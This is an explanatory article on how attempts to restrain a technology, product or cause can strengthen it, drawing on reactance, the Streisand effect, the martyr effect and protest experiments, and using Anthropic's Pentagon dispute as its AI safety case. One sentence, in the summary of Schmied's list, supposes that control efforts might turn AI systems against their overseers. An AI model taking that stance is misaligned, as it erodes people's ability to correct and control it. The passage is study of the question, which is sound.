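# When Attempts to Restrain a Technology, Leader or Product Strengthen It: Backlash and Martyr Effects in AI Safety

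## What counts as a backfire

Attempts to restrain a technology, leader or product sometimes strengthen it, because people rally to it, seek it out or organise against whoever tried to restrain it. Political scientists have studied this reaction in fights over civil rights and immigration, and marketing researchers in consumer boycotts. People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, now worry that their own campaigns and rules could provoke the same reaction.

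In late February 2026 the US Defense Department ended its contract with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Within days Claude was the top app in the United States, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), and the company was soon getting more than a million sign-ups a day. But Anthropic also lost big partnerships with defence contractors, as Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported, so it is unclear whether the punishment hurt or helped the company.

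An attempt to restrain a technology, leader or product backfires if the target ends up stronger than it would have been without the attempt. A chart of downloads is not enough to establish this.

### The terms

An intervention is an act meant to slow, restrict, remove or punish something, such as a ban, boycott, lawsuit or dismissal. Its target is the technology, product, person, company or movement it is supposed to weaken. The audience is everyone whose reaction can help or hurt the target, including users, staff, investors, voters and officials. These groups rarely all react the same way. In the Anthropic case, the company gained phone users and lost defence contractors.

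A backlash is a hostile reaction to an intervention, whether or not it outweighs what the intervention achieved. A backfire occurs when the target ends up stronger than it would have been without the intervention. A martyr effect is a gain in support because the audience sees the target's punishment as unjust. Sign-up figures for Claude count people who downloaded it out of sympathy for Anthropic, who were part of a martyr effect, together with people who downloaded it only because the news had made them aware of it, who were not.

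Other writers define backfire differently, and the definition affects how common it appears. Alex Kustov, a political scientist, argues in Good Authority's *Good to Know* (2024) that a public backlash must be intense, enduring and widespread, and must threaten the cause that set it off. He finds few cases that meet this standard. *Elite-Led Mobilization and Gay Rights* (2021) similarly requires a sharply negative and enduring change in opinion. A growing body of academic research finds no such turn in opinion against gay rights, although journalists and pundits have long described one. The paper attributes the visible opposition mainly to leaders and organised groups.

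Brian Martin, who studies the tactics of protest, uses a much looser test in *Backfire basics* (International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, 2016), where an attack backfires if it creates more support for, or attention to, its target. By that definition, the Pentagon's move backfired as soon as Claude topped the app chart. But attention is a weak measure of strength, since a target can gain it and still lose customers, votes or its licence to operate. Even with so loose a test, Martin thinks most injustices by powerful groups do not backfire, because the powerful have ways of reducing outrage. For an act to backfire, he argues, people must see it as unfair or excessive, and word of it must reach the audiences that matter.

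### Net effect

A small piece of arithmetic keeps backlash and backfire apart:

net effect = direct effect − reaction

An intervention backfires only when the audience's reaction strengthens the target more than the direct effect weakens it. The direct effect is how much weaker the target would become if the audience did not react. Both effects have to be measured in the same units and over the same period.

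Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, and a government bars its own employees from using it. The chatbot loses 400,000 users because of the ban, and 150,000 members of the public sign up in protest. Newspapers will accurately report a surge of sign-ups, but the chatbot now has 750,000 users, 250,000 fewer than before. The ban caused a backlash but did not backfire. If 500,000 people had signed up in protest, the chatbot would have 1,100,000 users, 100,000 more than it started with, and the ban would have backfired.

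The example assumes that the number of users would otherwise have stayed the same, which is rarely true of a new technology. Suppose the chatbot was on course for 1,300,000 users by the end of the year but, with the rule in place, reached 1,100,000. Its makers could announce that it had grown by a tenth since the rule took effect, even though the rule had left it with 200,000 fewer users than it would otherwise have had. A backfire has to be judged against the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the intervention, and nobody can observe that. Kustov concedes that any claim of backlash involves a guess about what would have happened without the trigger, and that reasonable people can disagree about the guess.

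### Evasion, adaptation and failure

People often use "backlash" for three things that involve no hostile reaction at all.

Users may get around the restriction. If 300,000 of the 400,000 employees keep using the chatbot on their own phones, the direct effect shrinks to 100,000, and the restriction has not increased support for the chatbot. Evasion can reduce the direct effect to zero, but it does not by itself make the total effect negative unless people who learn to evade one rule go on to evade others.

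Britain's age checks for online pornography, in force since July 2025, show evasion on a large scale. Daily users of VPN apps, which can disguise a user's location, doubled to about 1.5 million after the checks began, according to BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), though nobody could tell how many of them were children. The communications regulator, Ofcom, found in its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) that many sites that had introduced checks lost traffic sharply, while some sites without checks gained it. Ofcom also tracked the devices of a panel of children. Five of them visited pornography sites both before and after the checks, and their visits to PornHub, the best-known site, fell from 122 to 8. One 14-year-old boy who had visited only PornHub before the checks visited 25 different services afterwards. Five children are too few to generalise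 from, but Ofcom's wider data also suggest that the checks cut access to the sites that applied them and that some of the demand moved elsewhere. That shift limits what the law achieves, but the law did not strengthen the sites that complied.

The target may adapt too, as when export controls on advanced chips spur the country they cut off to build its own chip industry. If the target adapts enough, the direct effect turns negative and the target ends up better off. This is a backfire without backlash, because it can happen without angering any audience.

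Some interventions fail without backfiring, like a boycott that hardly any shoppers join. Opponents of a measure have a motive to call its failure a backfire. But failures and backfires need different remedies. Stricter enforcement may rescue a rule that people are ignoring, and may make matters worse if the rule itself angers them.

### When to look, and at what

In July 2020 the chief executive of Goya, a large Latin food brand, publicly praised President Trump. Critics called for a boycott and supporters for a "buycott", a campaign to buy more. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Tuchman, Liaukonyte and Zhu, 2022) used household purchase records to measure the combined effect. The boycott dominated social media and the news, and Anna Tuchman said in Kellogg Insight's *How Much Do Boycotts Affect a Company's Bottom Line?* that without sales data "you'd think it's probably catastrophic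 for the brand." Goya's sales actually rose by 22 per cent, but the increase disappeared within three weeks.

The boycott looked like a backfire after one week but a failure after a month. The researchers found no strong fall in sales in heavily Democratic counties to offset the 56.4 per cent jump in heavily Republican ones, and Latino shoppers, the brand's core customers, did not significantly cut their purchases. Even the one-week result may overstate the backfire, because some of the extra buyers may have been rewarding the chief executive for his remarks and would have done so without a boycott.

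Britain's rush to VPNs faded too. Daily users were down to 900,000 by November 2025, according to BMG Research. If 1.5 million was a doubling, about 750,000 people used the apps daily before the rush, and the November figure was still roughly a fifth higher. A short window can also mislead in the other direction, because organised opposition takes longer to build than a burst of downloads. An intervention that seems to provoke little backlash in its first week may face serious opposition a year later.

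Whether an intervention backfired can also depend on which outcome is measured. After Uganda's government taxed the use of social media, *Taxing dissent* (2019) finds, the number of users fell while collective action increased. The paper attributes the increase partly to the tax's visibility, which gave people a common signal to act on. The tax worked if the government wanted fewer people on social media, but backfired if it wanted less protest. In the Anthropic case, consumer sign-ups and defence partnerships also moved in opposite directions. Because attention, sales, votes and power can move separately, the fair test is how the intervention affected the outcome it was meant to change, chosen before anyone has seen the results.

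### Why AI safety writers worry

Much AI safety work consists of interventions such as campaigns for regulation, calls to pause development, and rules that limit what a model may do. Some of the people who do this work have begun to ask whether it might do more harm than good.

In an October 2025 interview excerpted in Anthony DiGiovanni's *Quotes*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, gave one reason why AI work can backfire. He argued that some people want global health work to have a lower priority, but nobody is pushing for the reverse of it. In AI, he said, a coalition is trying to do the exact opposite of almost anything one proposes, which makes it easy to annoy people and polarise them against you. He thinks the odds that well-meant work in the field helps are worse than 51 to 49.

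Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, starts from that estimate and describes how such efforts could do harm. Activists can polarise people against the cause, bad regulation can make things worse, and weak safety work can create a false sense of security. Safety activity has also already helped to found three of the leading AI companies, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Attempts to control AI systems might even worsen the systems' own attitude towards their overseers, in which case the backlash would come from the AI itself. A commenter under Schmied's post added that people persuaded by warnings of catastrophe might turn to violence, though Schmied doubted that this was a major danger.

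Most of the effects on these lists are not backlash in the sense of a hostile reaction. The writer Wei Dai, in another passage that DiGiovanni quotes, argues that solving the safety problems executives can already see will bring forward the release of powerful systems and leave less time for the problems they cannot see. In that case the intervention works as intended but worsens something else, without angering anyone. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, describes a similar trade-off, in which a handful of AI companies is easier to coordinate and regulate than a crowd but leaves very powerful technology in very few hands. The effects that come closest to backlash are the polarisation of the public and the annoyance of influential people.

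The evidence behind the worry is thin. Karnofsky cites stories he has heard of safety workers who irritated the wrong person. Schmied very tentatively guesses that there is a 60 per cent chance AI safety work has been net positive so far. DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can weigh an intervention's upsides and downsides precisely enough to call it good or bad on balance without making an arbitrary choice.

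There is also reason to distrust warnings of backlash in general. Kustov recalls that opponents of school desegregation in the 1950s claimed, often disingenuously, that moving too fast would only stir up white resentment. Many supporters of gay rights sincerely feared that rapid change would provoke similar resentment, but in most cases support kept rising. An advocate who heeds every such warning gives up measures that would have worked, and lists of backfires don't include those losses.

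### How researchers estimate the counterfactual

To estimate an intervention's effect rather than guess at it, researchers need an approximation of what would have happened without it. They have a few ways to get one, and some provide much stronger evidence than others.

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people to groups at random. They might show half of a large sample a news story about a disruptive protest and the other half a neutral story, then ask everyone what they think of the protesters' cause. Because the two halves differ only by chance, the answers of those who read the neutral story show, on average, what the others would have thought if they had not read about the protest. These experiments are less realistic, since they measure what people tell a survey a few minutes later, and researchers cannot randomly assign a national ban.

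A natural experiment compares groups that an outside event has divided. For example, Italy's sudden ban on ChatGPT in 2023 applied to programmers in Milan but not in Lyon, and neither group had chosen its location with the ban in mind.

Difference-in-differences is a common way to estimate the effect in such a case. IPP's *Difference-in-differences* describes it as comparing the changes in an affected group with those in an unaffected one. Suppose daily sign-ups for a service rise from 100 to 160 in a country that restricts it, and from 100 to 140 in a neighbouring country that does not. The neighbour's rise of 40 suggests how much of the first country's rise of 60 would have happened anyway, perhaps because the company had just released a better version. The remaining 20 is the estimated effect of the restriction. The method assumes that, without the restriction, sign-ups in the two countries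 would have changed by the same amount.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) studied Italy's ban on ChatGPT using the coding output of more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Italian programmers' output fell by around half in the first two business days and then recovered, while use of tools for getting around the ban rose. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) used data on more than 36,000 users and found more mixed results. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. Even a well-designed study can reach a different result when the data change.

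Backlash is harder to measure with this method because news of a ban crosses borders, and people the ban doesn't cover may react too. In July 2026 the Indian streaming service Zee5 removed the film *Satluj* in India. *Satluj Boosts Zee5 Overseas Downloads By 374% Amid Controversy* (Iqbal, 2026) reports, citing a single unnamed source, that Zee5's monthly downloads outside India rose by about 374 per cent. A study that used overseas viewers as the unaffected comparison group would get the wrong answer.

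The *Satluj* figure is a case report that describes what happened to one target after one intervention, with nothing to compare it to. The UK government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation* ranks simple before-and-after comparisons among the weaker designs because other factors could have changed the later figure, unless the policy is the only plausible explanation, which is rare. Claude's surge has another plausible explanation. Axios reported that hours after Anthropic lost its contract, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, and some social media users called for people to dump ChatGPT. Some of Claude's new users were therefore probably leaving ChatGPT, and it is unknown how many would have signed up that week anyway. The figures make it hard to argue that the Pentagon's action reduced consumer demand for Claude in the first week, but they don't show how much of the increase it caused.

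## How restraining something could strengthen it

The people who rushed to Claude may have resented the Pentagon's interference, felt loyal to Anthropic or just been curious about an app in the news. Each motive fits a different explanation of how restraint can strengthen its target, and the explanations differ on who would react, how quickly and for how long.

### Reactance

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people who feel they are losing a freedom become motivated to get it back. He called this motivation reactance. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) breaks the process into four steps. A person believes they are free to do something, which means they know about it and feel able to do it. Something then threatens that freedom or removes it. The person reacts, typically with anger and hostile thoughts, and then tries to restore the freedom.

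The most direct way to restore a lost freedom is to do the forbidden thing. Rosenberg and colleagues cite a study in which underage college students drank more after the drinking age rose from 18 to 21. People who can't do the forbidden thing may encourage others to do it, or turn on whoever imposed the restriction. Forbidding something also often makes it more attractive.

Brehm expected a stronger reaction when the threat was severe and when nothing else could meet the same need. Experiments support the point about severity, but researchers have hardly studied substitutes. The encyclopedia entry *Reactance Theory* describes a 1977 experiment by Brehm and Weinraub in which children were more likely to choose a toy behind a barrier if the barrier was high and the other toy was of a different kind. If Brehm was right, a ban should anger the target's users most, especially those without a good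 replacement, and should anger people who had never thought of using it less, since they lose no freedom.

A detergent ban provided a test outside the laboratory. On 1 January 1972 the Florida county that includes Miami outlawed laundry detergents containing phosphates, which pollute water. Mazis (1975), in *Antipollution Measures and Psychological Reactance Theory*, compared 76 housewives in Miami with 45 in Tampa, where phosphates were still legal. Seven to nine weeks into the ban, the Miami women rated phosphate detergent higher than the Tampa women did on all seven qualities he asked about. For stain removal, the average rating was 8.00 in Miami and 6.96 in Tampa on an 11-point scale. The Miami women were also less supportive of laws against phosphates.

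Mazis then compared women within Miami. One manufacturer had quickly brought out phosphate-free versions of its brands, so 23 of the women could keep buying their usual brand, while 44 had to switch. Both groups thought equally well of the old detergents, but the switchers thought worse of the new ones. About 71 per cent of the switchers believed the new detergents cost more to use, against 30 per cent of the women who had kept their brand. Mazis concluded that reactance mainly made people dislike the replacement and did less to make them want the banned product. He suggested that the women already liked their old detergent so much that their opinion of it had little room to rise.

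Mazis interviewed nobody before the ban, so the two cities may already have differed. Weeks of washing with weaker detergent may also have made the old kind look better. Some Miami households smuggled in or hoarded phosphate detergent, but Mazis couldn't tell whether the ban had made them like it more or they had always preferred it. Evading one restriction may also teach people tricks for getting other restricted things, which is called the gateway effect.

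Reactance may be short-lived. *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation* (Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm, 2025) reports that people resisted new rules more before they took effect than afterwards, based on six experiments and surveys of nearly 50,000 people. The surveys covered workplace smoking bans in Europe, seat-belt laws in the United States and lower speed limits in the Netherlands, according to Becker (2025), a press officer at the Technical University of Munich. In the experiments, half the participants read that a measure was about to come in and half that it had been in place for a year. The second group only imagined living under the rule, but the surveys, which covered real laws, showed the same pattern.

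The researchers' explanation is that people first think about what they will lose, then notice what society gains once the change has happened. Rosenberg and colleagues describe another way reactance can end, in which people give up after repeatedly failing to regain a freedom. People may therefore stay angry longer about a rule they expect to be reversed than about one they consider settled.

Not everyone reacts against a restriction. University of Notre Dame's *When safety rules backfire* reports that conservatives, but not liberals, used their phones in vehicles more after a restriction. The reaction can also affect behavior the rule doesn't cover. Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues (2021), in *Vaccination policy reactance*, found in Germany and the United States that reactance to compulsory COVID-19 vaccination could reduce people's intention to get a flu jab, an effect that would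 be missed by measuring only COVID-19 vaccinations.

### Forbidden fruit

People may also want a banned thing because they infer from the ban that it is worth having. Psychologists call the attraction of restricted things the forbidden-fruit effect and often explain it by reactance, but this inference could produce the effect without any anger. If it does, both newcomers and existing users should want the thing, including some who think the ban is fair.

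Most of the experiments concern age ratings and content warnings. *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents* (Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof, 2012) lists nine earlier experiments, seven of which found a forbidden-fruit effect in at least some conditions. But many of those experiments gave participants little information besides the warning. In one, British students saw a list of nine rock albums and learned that one of them was the only album declared legally obscene in Great Britain. They ranked it higher than a control group did. In others, the researchers printed the warnings in capitals and surrounded them with asterisks.

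Gosselt and colleagues showed 657 Dutch schoolchildren the covers of real films and games, some with the usual age and warning symbols and some without. The symbols did not make the films and games more attractive. An earlier American study using real album covers found that a warning label made the albums less appealing.

Small warning symbols therefore seem unlikely to make children seek out forbidden films. A government ban that leads the news is more like the capitals and asterisks, so the Dutch result does not rule out a forbidden-fruit effect for such a ban.

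### The Streisand effect

In 2003 the singer Barbra Streisand sued the photographer Kenneth Adelman for $50 million over a picture that showed her house in Malibu. The picture was one of thousands in the California Coastal Records Project, which documents coastal erosion. *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire* (Jansen and Martin, 2015) reports that people had downloaded it six times before the lawsuit, and that two of those downloads were by her lawyers. After the lawsuit drew publicity, people downloaded it more than 420,000 times within a month. A court dismissed the case that December.

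Streisand's lawyers said that they had first asked only for her name to be removed from the website, and that they sued after Adelman refused, according to *Streisand effect*, an entry on a word-history site. They also tried to keep the lawsuit secret by filing it under seal, but failed, according to *Twenty Years Ago Today* on the technology blog Techdirt. If the lawsuit had stayed secret, most people would probably never have heard of the picture. Techdirt's founder, Mike Masnick, named the effect a year and a half later in his post *Since When Is It Illegal To Just Mention A Trademark Online?* (2005), after a Florida beach resort objected to a website's photograph of one of its urinals.

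The Streisand effect, unlike reactance, doesn't require people to be angry or feel that they have lost a freedom. Someone tries to suppress an obscure thing, the attempt makes the news, and people who had never heard of it look it up. The effect should be largest for obscure targets, since few people are left to discover a product that is already well known. Streisand's lawsuit clearly backfired, because it drew the attention she was trying to prevent.

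Hagenbach and Koessler (2017), in *The Streisand effect*, combine suppression with the forbidden-fruit inference in a mathematical model. A star knows whether a picture of her is embarrassing, but the public doesn't. If she censors it, people find it harder to see, but they also suspect that it is worth seeing and search harder. A simplified version of the trade-off, with publicity added, is:

viewers = people who know of the picture × share who search × chance that a search succeeds

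Suppose a million people know of the picture, 1 per cent of them search for it and every search succeeds, so 10,000 people see it. Now suppose that, after the star censors it, only one search in four succeeds. If 3 per cent of the million search, 7,500 people see the picture and the censorship has worked. If 10 per cent search, 25,000 people see it and the censorship has backfired. Publicity can also make the censorship backfire. If twice as many people hear of the picture, a search rate of 3 per cent produces 15,000 viewers.

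This kind of attention should arrive within hours or days and then fade. Jansen and Martin quote the Roman historian Tacitus, who observed that people hunted for writings censored under Nero while it was dangerous to own them, and forgot them once they were easy to get. A product may keep some of the people who came to look, but only if they like it.

The famous cases also give a poor idea of how often the effect occurs, because the most successful censorship never becomes public. As Jansen and Martin point out, collections of these cases include only censorship that failed, usually spectacularly, and have no control group.

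### Outrage at injustice

People with no interest in using the target may still come to its aid if they think someone has treated it unjustly. Gene Sharp, a scholar of nonviolent resistance, described in 1973 how this happens when governments attack peaceful protesters. He called it political jiu-jitsu, after the martial art in which a fighter turns an opponent's force against him. If the protesters stay peaceful, the violence looks unprovoked, so bystanders sympathise with them, more of the people they speak for join in, and some of the government's own officials and soldiers begin to waver. The government can more credibly call its violence self-defence if the protesters fight back.

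Brian Martin's backfire model extends the idea to injustices that involve no violence. In it, the two sides compete over how unfair the act looks and how far the news of it spreads. Jansen and Martin list five tactics that censors use to reduce outrage:

- They hide what they have done. In 2009 the trading company Trafigura obtained a court order that stopped the British press from reporting a parliamentary question about toxic waste, or even mentioning the order.
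- They discredit the target. For years, people dismissed the reporters who pursued rumours of American plots against Fidel Castro as part of a lunatic fringe.
- They reinterpret the act by lying, playing down the harm, blaming someone else or describing it in kinder terms. A Scottish council that banned a nine-year-old from photographing her school lunches said the pictures had made catering staff fear for their jobs.
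- They go through official channels, such as courts and complaints procedures, to make the act look just.
- They intimidate people, or reward them for keeping quiet, for instance with a legal settlement that includes a gag clause.

Opponents can counter by publicising the act, showing the target's worth, calling the act unjust, rallying the public instead of trusting official procedures, and refusing threats and rewards. In Trafigura's case, Twitter users worked out overnight which company and which question the order concerned, and the company had dropped the order by midday. The US government could officially deny the plots against Castro for about 15 years. A Senate inquiry confirmed in 1975 that the CIA had enlisted the mafia to kill him, but Jansen and Martin argue that the public, which had just lived through Watergate, was already worn out by outrage.

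The model also explains why Streisand fared so badly. She could not keep the story quiet once it was out, and she did not try to discredit Adelman. Her demand for $50 million might have frightened him into backing down if it had stayed private, but once it was public it made her look unreasonable.

The model is easier to apply to a finished case than to a new one, because an analyst can say after any backfire that the tactics failed, and after any quiet outcome that they worked. A fair test would measure how many people heard of a punishment, how unjust they thought it was, and whether their support for the target then changed. If outrage causes the backfire, people with no previous tie to the target should become more supportive of it, and a harsher punishment should have this effect on more of them. People who think the punishment is fair should not change their support.

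### The martyr effect

The martyr effect relies on loyalty. Supporters regard the target as one of their own, so when an outsider punishes it, they feel that their whole group is under attack and defend the target to defend the group. Supporters who had been drifting away may return, because criticising the target now feels like siding with the attacker. They may also question the accuser's motives instead of weighing the accusation on its merits.

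If loyalty drives the backlash, support should grow among people who already lean towards the target, whereas general outrage can also win over strangers. Opponents may welcome the punishment, so opinion should polarise. Sympathisers should rally most when the punisher belongs to a rival group, and less when people from their own side support the punishment.

Rosenberg and colleagues describe the nearest laboratory finding, vicarious reactance. People who see someone else lose a freedom also feel reactance, but their bodies respond later than when the loss is their own. That supports the idea that punishing one person can stir up others, but it doesn't show that the others will vote for that person, give them money or buy their product.

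The size of the gain depends on how many sympathisers the target has yet to win over. Suppose a politician's party makes up 40 per cent of the electorate, and 90 per cent of its voters already support him. Even if his punishment wins over the remaining 10 per cent, he gains only 4 percentage points in a general election, and he may lose as many among everyone else. But if half of the party's voters prefer a rival in a primary, the same effect could win him the nomination. The martyr effect can therefore be large within a group and small outside it, so a surge among a target's supporters is weak evidence that wider public opinion has shifted in the target's favour.

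### Countermobilisation

An intervention may also strengthen the other side by giving it a reason to organise. Political scientists have debated how this happens mostly in the context of civil rights and gay rights in the United States, where a push for equal rights, often through the courts, might strengthen the opposition to it.

One theory is what *Elite Mobilization* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) calls mass opinion backlash. People who feel that a change puts their safety, status or values at risk turn lastingly against the policy or the group behind it, and vote accordingly. Some evidence fits this theory, including studies that found fewer Americans thought gay relationships should be legal after the Supreme Court struck down laws against gay sex in *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003).

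Bishin and colleagues favour a rival theory, elite-led mobilisation, in which the leaders of organised groups already oppose the change and want money, popular support and access to politicians. When a court ruling or new law makes the news, these leaders tell sympathisers that their values are under threat, ask them for donations and urge them to vote. National donors and organisers supply the strategy, and local figures such as pastors reach the voters. In this account, few people change their minds, but many who already disagreed become active.

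The theories predict different patterns of money, votes and opinion. If public anger drives the opposition, many people should make small donations, most donors should live where the policy applies, and polls should turn against it. If leaders drive the opposition, the money should come in a few large donations, which could be from anywhere in the country, and turnout should rise mainly among the groups those leaders target, whatever the polls show.

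Bishin and colleagues tested these predictions on a case that journalists had treated as a classic backlash. Iowa's Supreme Court legalised gay marriage in April 2009, and in November 2010 voters removed three of its judges, the first to lose such a vote in the 48 years that Iowa had held them. But the campaign to remove them began only in August 2010, when a defeated candidate for governor launched it. Six contributions totalling $990,851 funded the campaign, and about 1 per cent of the money came from within Iowa. By comparison, the Democrat who lost badly in that year's Senate race in Iowa had 1,623 donors.

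The judges' names were on the back of the ballot, so the campaign told religious conservatives to turn it over. In counties with many evangelical Christians, far fewer people skipped the judges' election than in 2002. Meanwhile, support for gay marriage in Iowa rose from 26.8 per cent at the time of the ruling to about 36 per cent in March 2011.

The donations are the strongest evidence that leaders drove the campaign, since a spontaneous public revolt would be unlikely to depend on six donors. The county voting figures are less convincing. They can't show how individuals voted, and the researchers used higher turnout as their sign of mass anger, although a close race for governor can also raise turnout. The two theories overlap, because the leaders needed an audience that was ready to listen. Most Iowans already disagreed with the court, so the campaign had to get them to turn over the ballot.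 The same researchers later tested the theories with experiments in *Elite-Led Mobilization and Gay Rights*.

Bishin and colleagues conclude that gay rights groups should not hold back for fear of turning the public against them. That is reassuring about public opinion, but the judges still lost their jobs. They could not have seen this coming from polls on gay marriage, though they might have by checking who was paying for the campaign.

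Organised opposition is slow to start but can last a long time. The groups that fought a gay rights ordinance in Miami in the late 1970s took their organisation to other cities. The Family Research Council, which pushed for state bans on gay marriage in 1996, was still campaigning when Iowa voted in 2010. Organised opponents can also make use of a movement's most extreme members, whose effect on support for its moderates is known as the radical flank effect.

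### What each mechanism predicts

One intervention can set off several of these reactions at once, so the best clues to a response's cause are its timing and the people behind it. Few of the theorists say when each reaction should appear, so some entries below are inferred from the steps each mechanism requires.

| Mechanism | Who moves | How fast | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactance | People who used the target or felt free to | At once, often before the rule takes effect | Fades as people adjust or give up |
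| Forbidden fruit | Newcomers who infer that the target is worth having | As soon as they hear of the ban | Until they can judge the target for themselves |
| Streisand effect | People who had not heard of the target | Within hours or days | Until the news moves on |
| Outrage at injustice | Onlookers, and some of the restrainer's own side | Once the news spreads, or never if it doesn't | While people remember the act and think it unjust |
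| Martyr effect | Existing sympathisers, especially lukewarm ones | Within days | While the group still feels under attack |
| Mass opinion backlash | The broad public | Soon after the event | Years, by definition |
| Elite-led mobilisation | Leaders, donors and people who already agree with them | Over months | Years, if the organisations survive |

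## Experiments on protest tactics and court rulings

Protests might also strengthen what they oppose. When climate activists block a motorway, for example, the oil industry gains if angry drivers turn against climate policy. Psychologists have tested for this reaction in randomised experiments, and political scientists have used the same method to look for backlash against court rulings.

### The activist's dilemma

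Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The activist's dilemma*, ran six experiments on extreme protest, meaning protest that people see as highly disruptive, harmful to others or both. They recruited hundreds of Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a paid-task website, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. Participants read about activists who used either moderate methods or extreme ones, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property, then said how much they supported the movement and whether they would join it.

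In all six experiments, participants gave less support to movements that used more extreme methods. In five of the six, their dislike of the protest also reduced their support for the movement's central cause. Their politics made little difference. Stanford's business school reports that conservatives became less supportive of an anti-abortion movement after reading that its activists had blocked the entrance to a clinic. Liberals also became less supportive of an anti-Trump movement when its protesters held up carloads of his supporters.

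The researchers attribute the loss of support to weaker social identification, the sense that a group is made up of people like oneself. In the last three experiments they measured each step of this process. Participants judged the extreme protest immoral, felt less emotional connection to the protesters, identified less with the movement and so supported it less. The order of the steps is less certain than the loss of support, because people may also stop identifying with a movement once they no longer support it.

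Public dislike of protesters helps their target only if it spreads to the cause. A driver can despise the people sitting in the road and still want the country to burn less oil. Later experiments have produced conflicting results on whether the dislike spreads.

Jarren Nylund, a graduate student in psychology at the University of Queensland, and colleagues ran two experiments on climate protests, according to Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). One involved 178 Australian psychology students and the other 511 people in Britain, chosen to match the country's mix of political views. Participants read about either a peaceful rally with placards or activists who blockaded a building and sprayed it with paint. The building was a fossil fuel company's headquarters in some versions and a shopping centre or department store in others.

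In both experiments, people considered the disruptive activists more immoral, identified less with them and supported their group less. But the British participants, whom the researchers questioned in more detail, were more concerned about climate change and more willing to act on it after reading about the disruptive protest than after reading about the rally. Nylund found no drop in support for the wider movement or for climate action. To the researchers' surprise, it made no difference whether the activists had targeted an oil company or ordinary shoppers.

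The experiment may have missed a small loss of support for the cause. If half of the 511 people read about each kind of protest, it would more often than not have missed a loss of less than about a sixth of a standard deviation. A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person's answer lies from the average.

### Counting the attention

James Ozden, a researcher at Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, objects that in experiments like those in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, everyone reads about a protest. The moderate and the extreme protest therefore get equal attention, which rarely happens outside a survey. A peaceful march may go unreported while a blockade leads the news. Ozden argues that an extreme protest may win more support in total, even if it wins less per person who hears of it, because many more people hear of it.

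The argument depends on a multiplication:

change in supporters = people who hear of the protest × change in support per person

Suppose a march reaches 1 million people and wins over 2 in every 100, which makes 20,000 new supporters. A blockade reaches 10 million and wins over 1 in every 100, which makes 100,000. Ozden is right in that case. But if the blockade puts off 1 in every 100, the movement loses 100,000 supporters, and the blockade's wider reach makes the loss bigger. An experiment that only compares extreme protests with moderate ones can't answer the important question of whether an extreme protest does better or worse than no protest at all.

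Waging Nonviolence (2022), a site that covers protest movements, argues that radical activists want a mixture of awareness, recruits and policy change, and usually don't care whether the public likes them.

Feinberg and his colleagues had already granted part of this, calling the problem a dilemma because extreme protest can raise awareness and put pressure on institutions while reducing popular support. Willer replies to activists that it is very hard to get noticed and win people over at the same time. According to Faunalytics' *Extreme And Effective Aren't The Same*, the researchers also accepted that their results might not hold outside controlled conditions. For example, if the police violently repress a protest, opinion may move towards the protesters even if they used extreme tactics.

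Other researchers have since added the missing comparison with people who read about no protest. The largest such experiment, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, used a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. Some read about one of four protests: a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. Compared with the control group, those who read about extreme protests were less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of both the activists and climate policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and the differences were larger for more extreme protests.

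Clara Vandeweerdt, a political scientist, found more mixed effects from news of two climate protests, a motorway blockade in Denmark and an interrupted snooker match in Britain. *The Paradox of Climate Protest* (University of Copenhagen, 2025) reports that people who had read about a protest were 10 to 19 per cent more likely than those who hadn't to name climate change as a major issue, but slightly less favourable to the activists' demands. Danes who read about a blockade against new motorways became more supportive of building them, while their general concern about climate change stayed the same.

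These experiments used a few protests that the researchers picked. For *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, Vandeweerdt and a colleague instead gathered every mainstream British news article about a disruptive environmental protest over two years. They drew 100 at random, giving widely read articles a better chance of selection. They compared 2,573 people who each read one article with 649 who read none.

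The share of people naming the environment as a top problem rose by 13 per cent, from a starting level of 13 per cent. The increase is presumably in percentage points, since a sample of this size could not detect a much smaller change. Support for three environmental policies rose by 3, from 47 per cent, and the share who saw themselves as environmentalists fell by 5, from 54 per cent. The researchers lean towards thinking the activism helped overall. When they asked twelve colleagues which mattered more, six leaned towards policy support, one towards environmentalist identity, and five thought it too uncertain to call.

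The French and British results on policy support point in opposite directions. The French participants read about protests chosen to be extreme, while the British articles were a fair sample of newspaper coverage, so the British result is a better guide to typical disruptive protests and the French one to the most extreme. Neither shows how long the effect lasts, because participants in both studies answered soon after reading a single article. Vandeweerdt and her colleague suggest that the effects of individual articles may accumulate or fade before they add up to anything.

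### The radical flank effect

A movement's moderates may gain from an extreme protest even if the extremists lose. The sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term "radical flank effect" in 1984, found that the rise of more radical black organisations in the 1960s brought moderate ones more money from white donors. The effect can also be negative if the public blames the moderates for what the radicals do.

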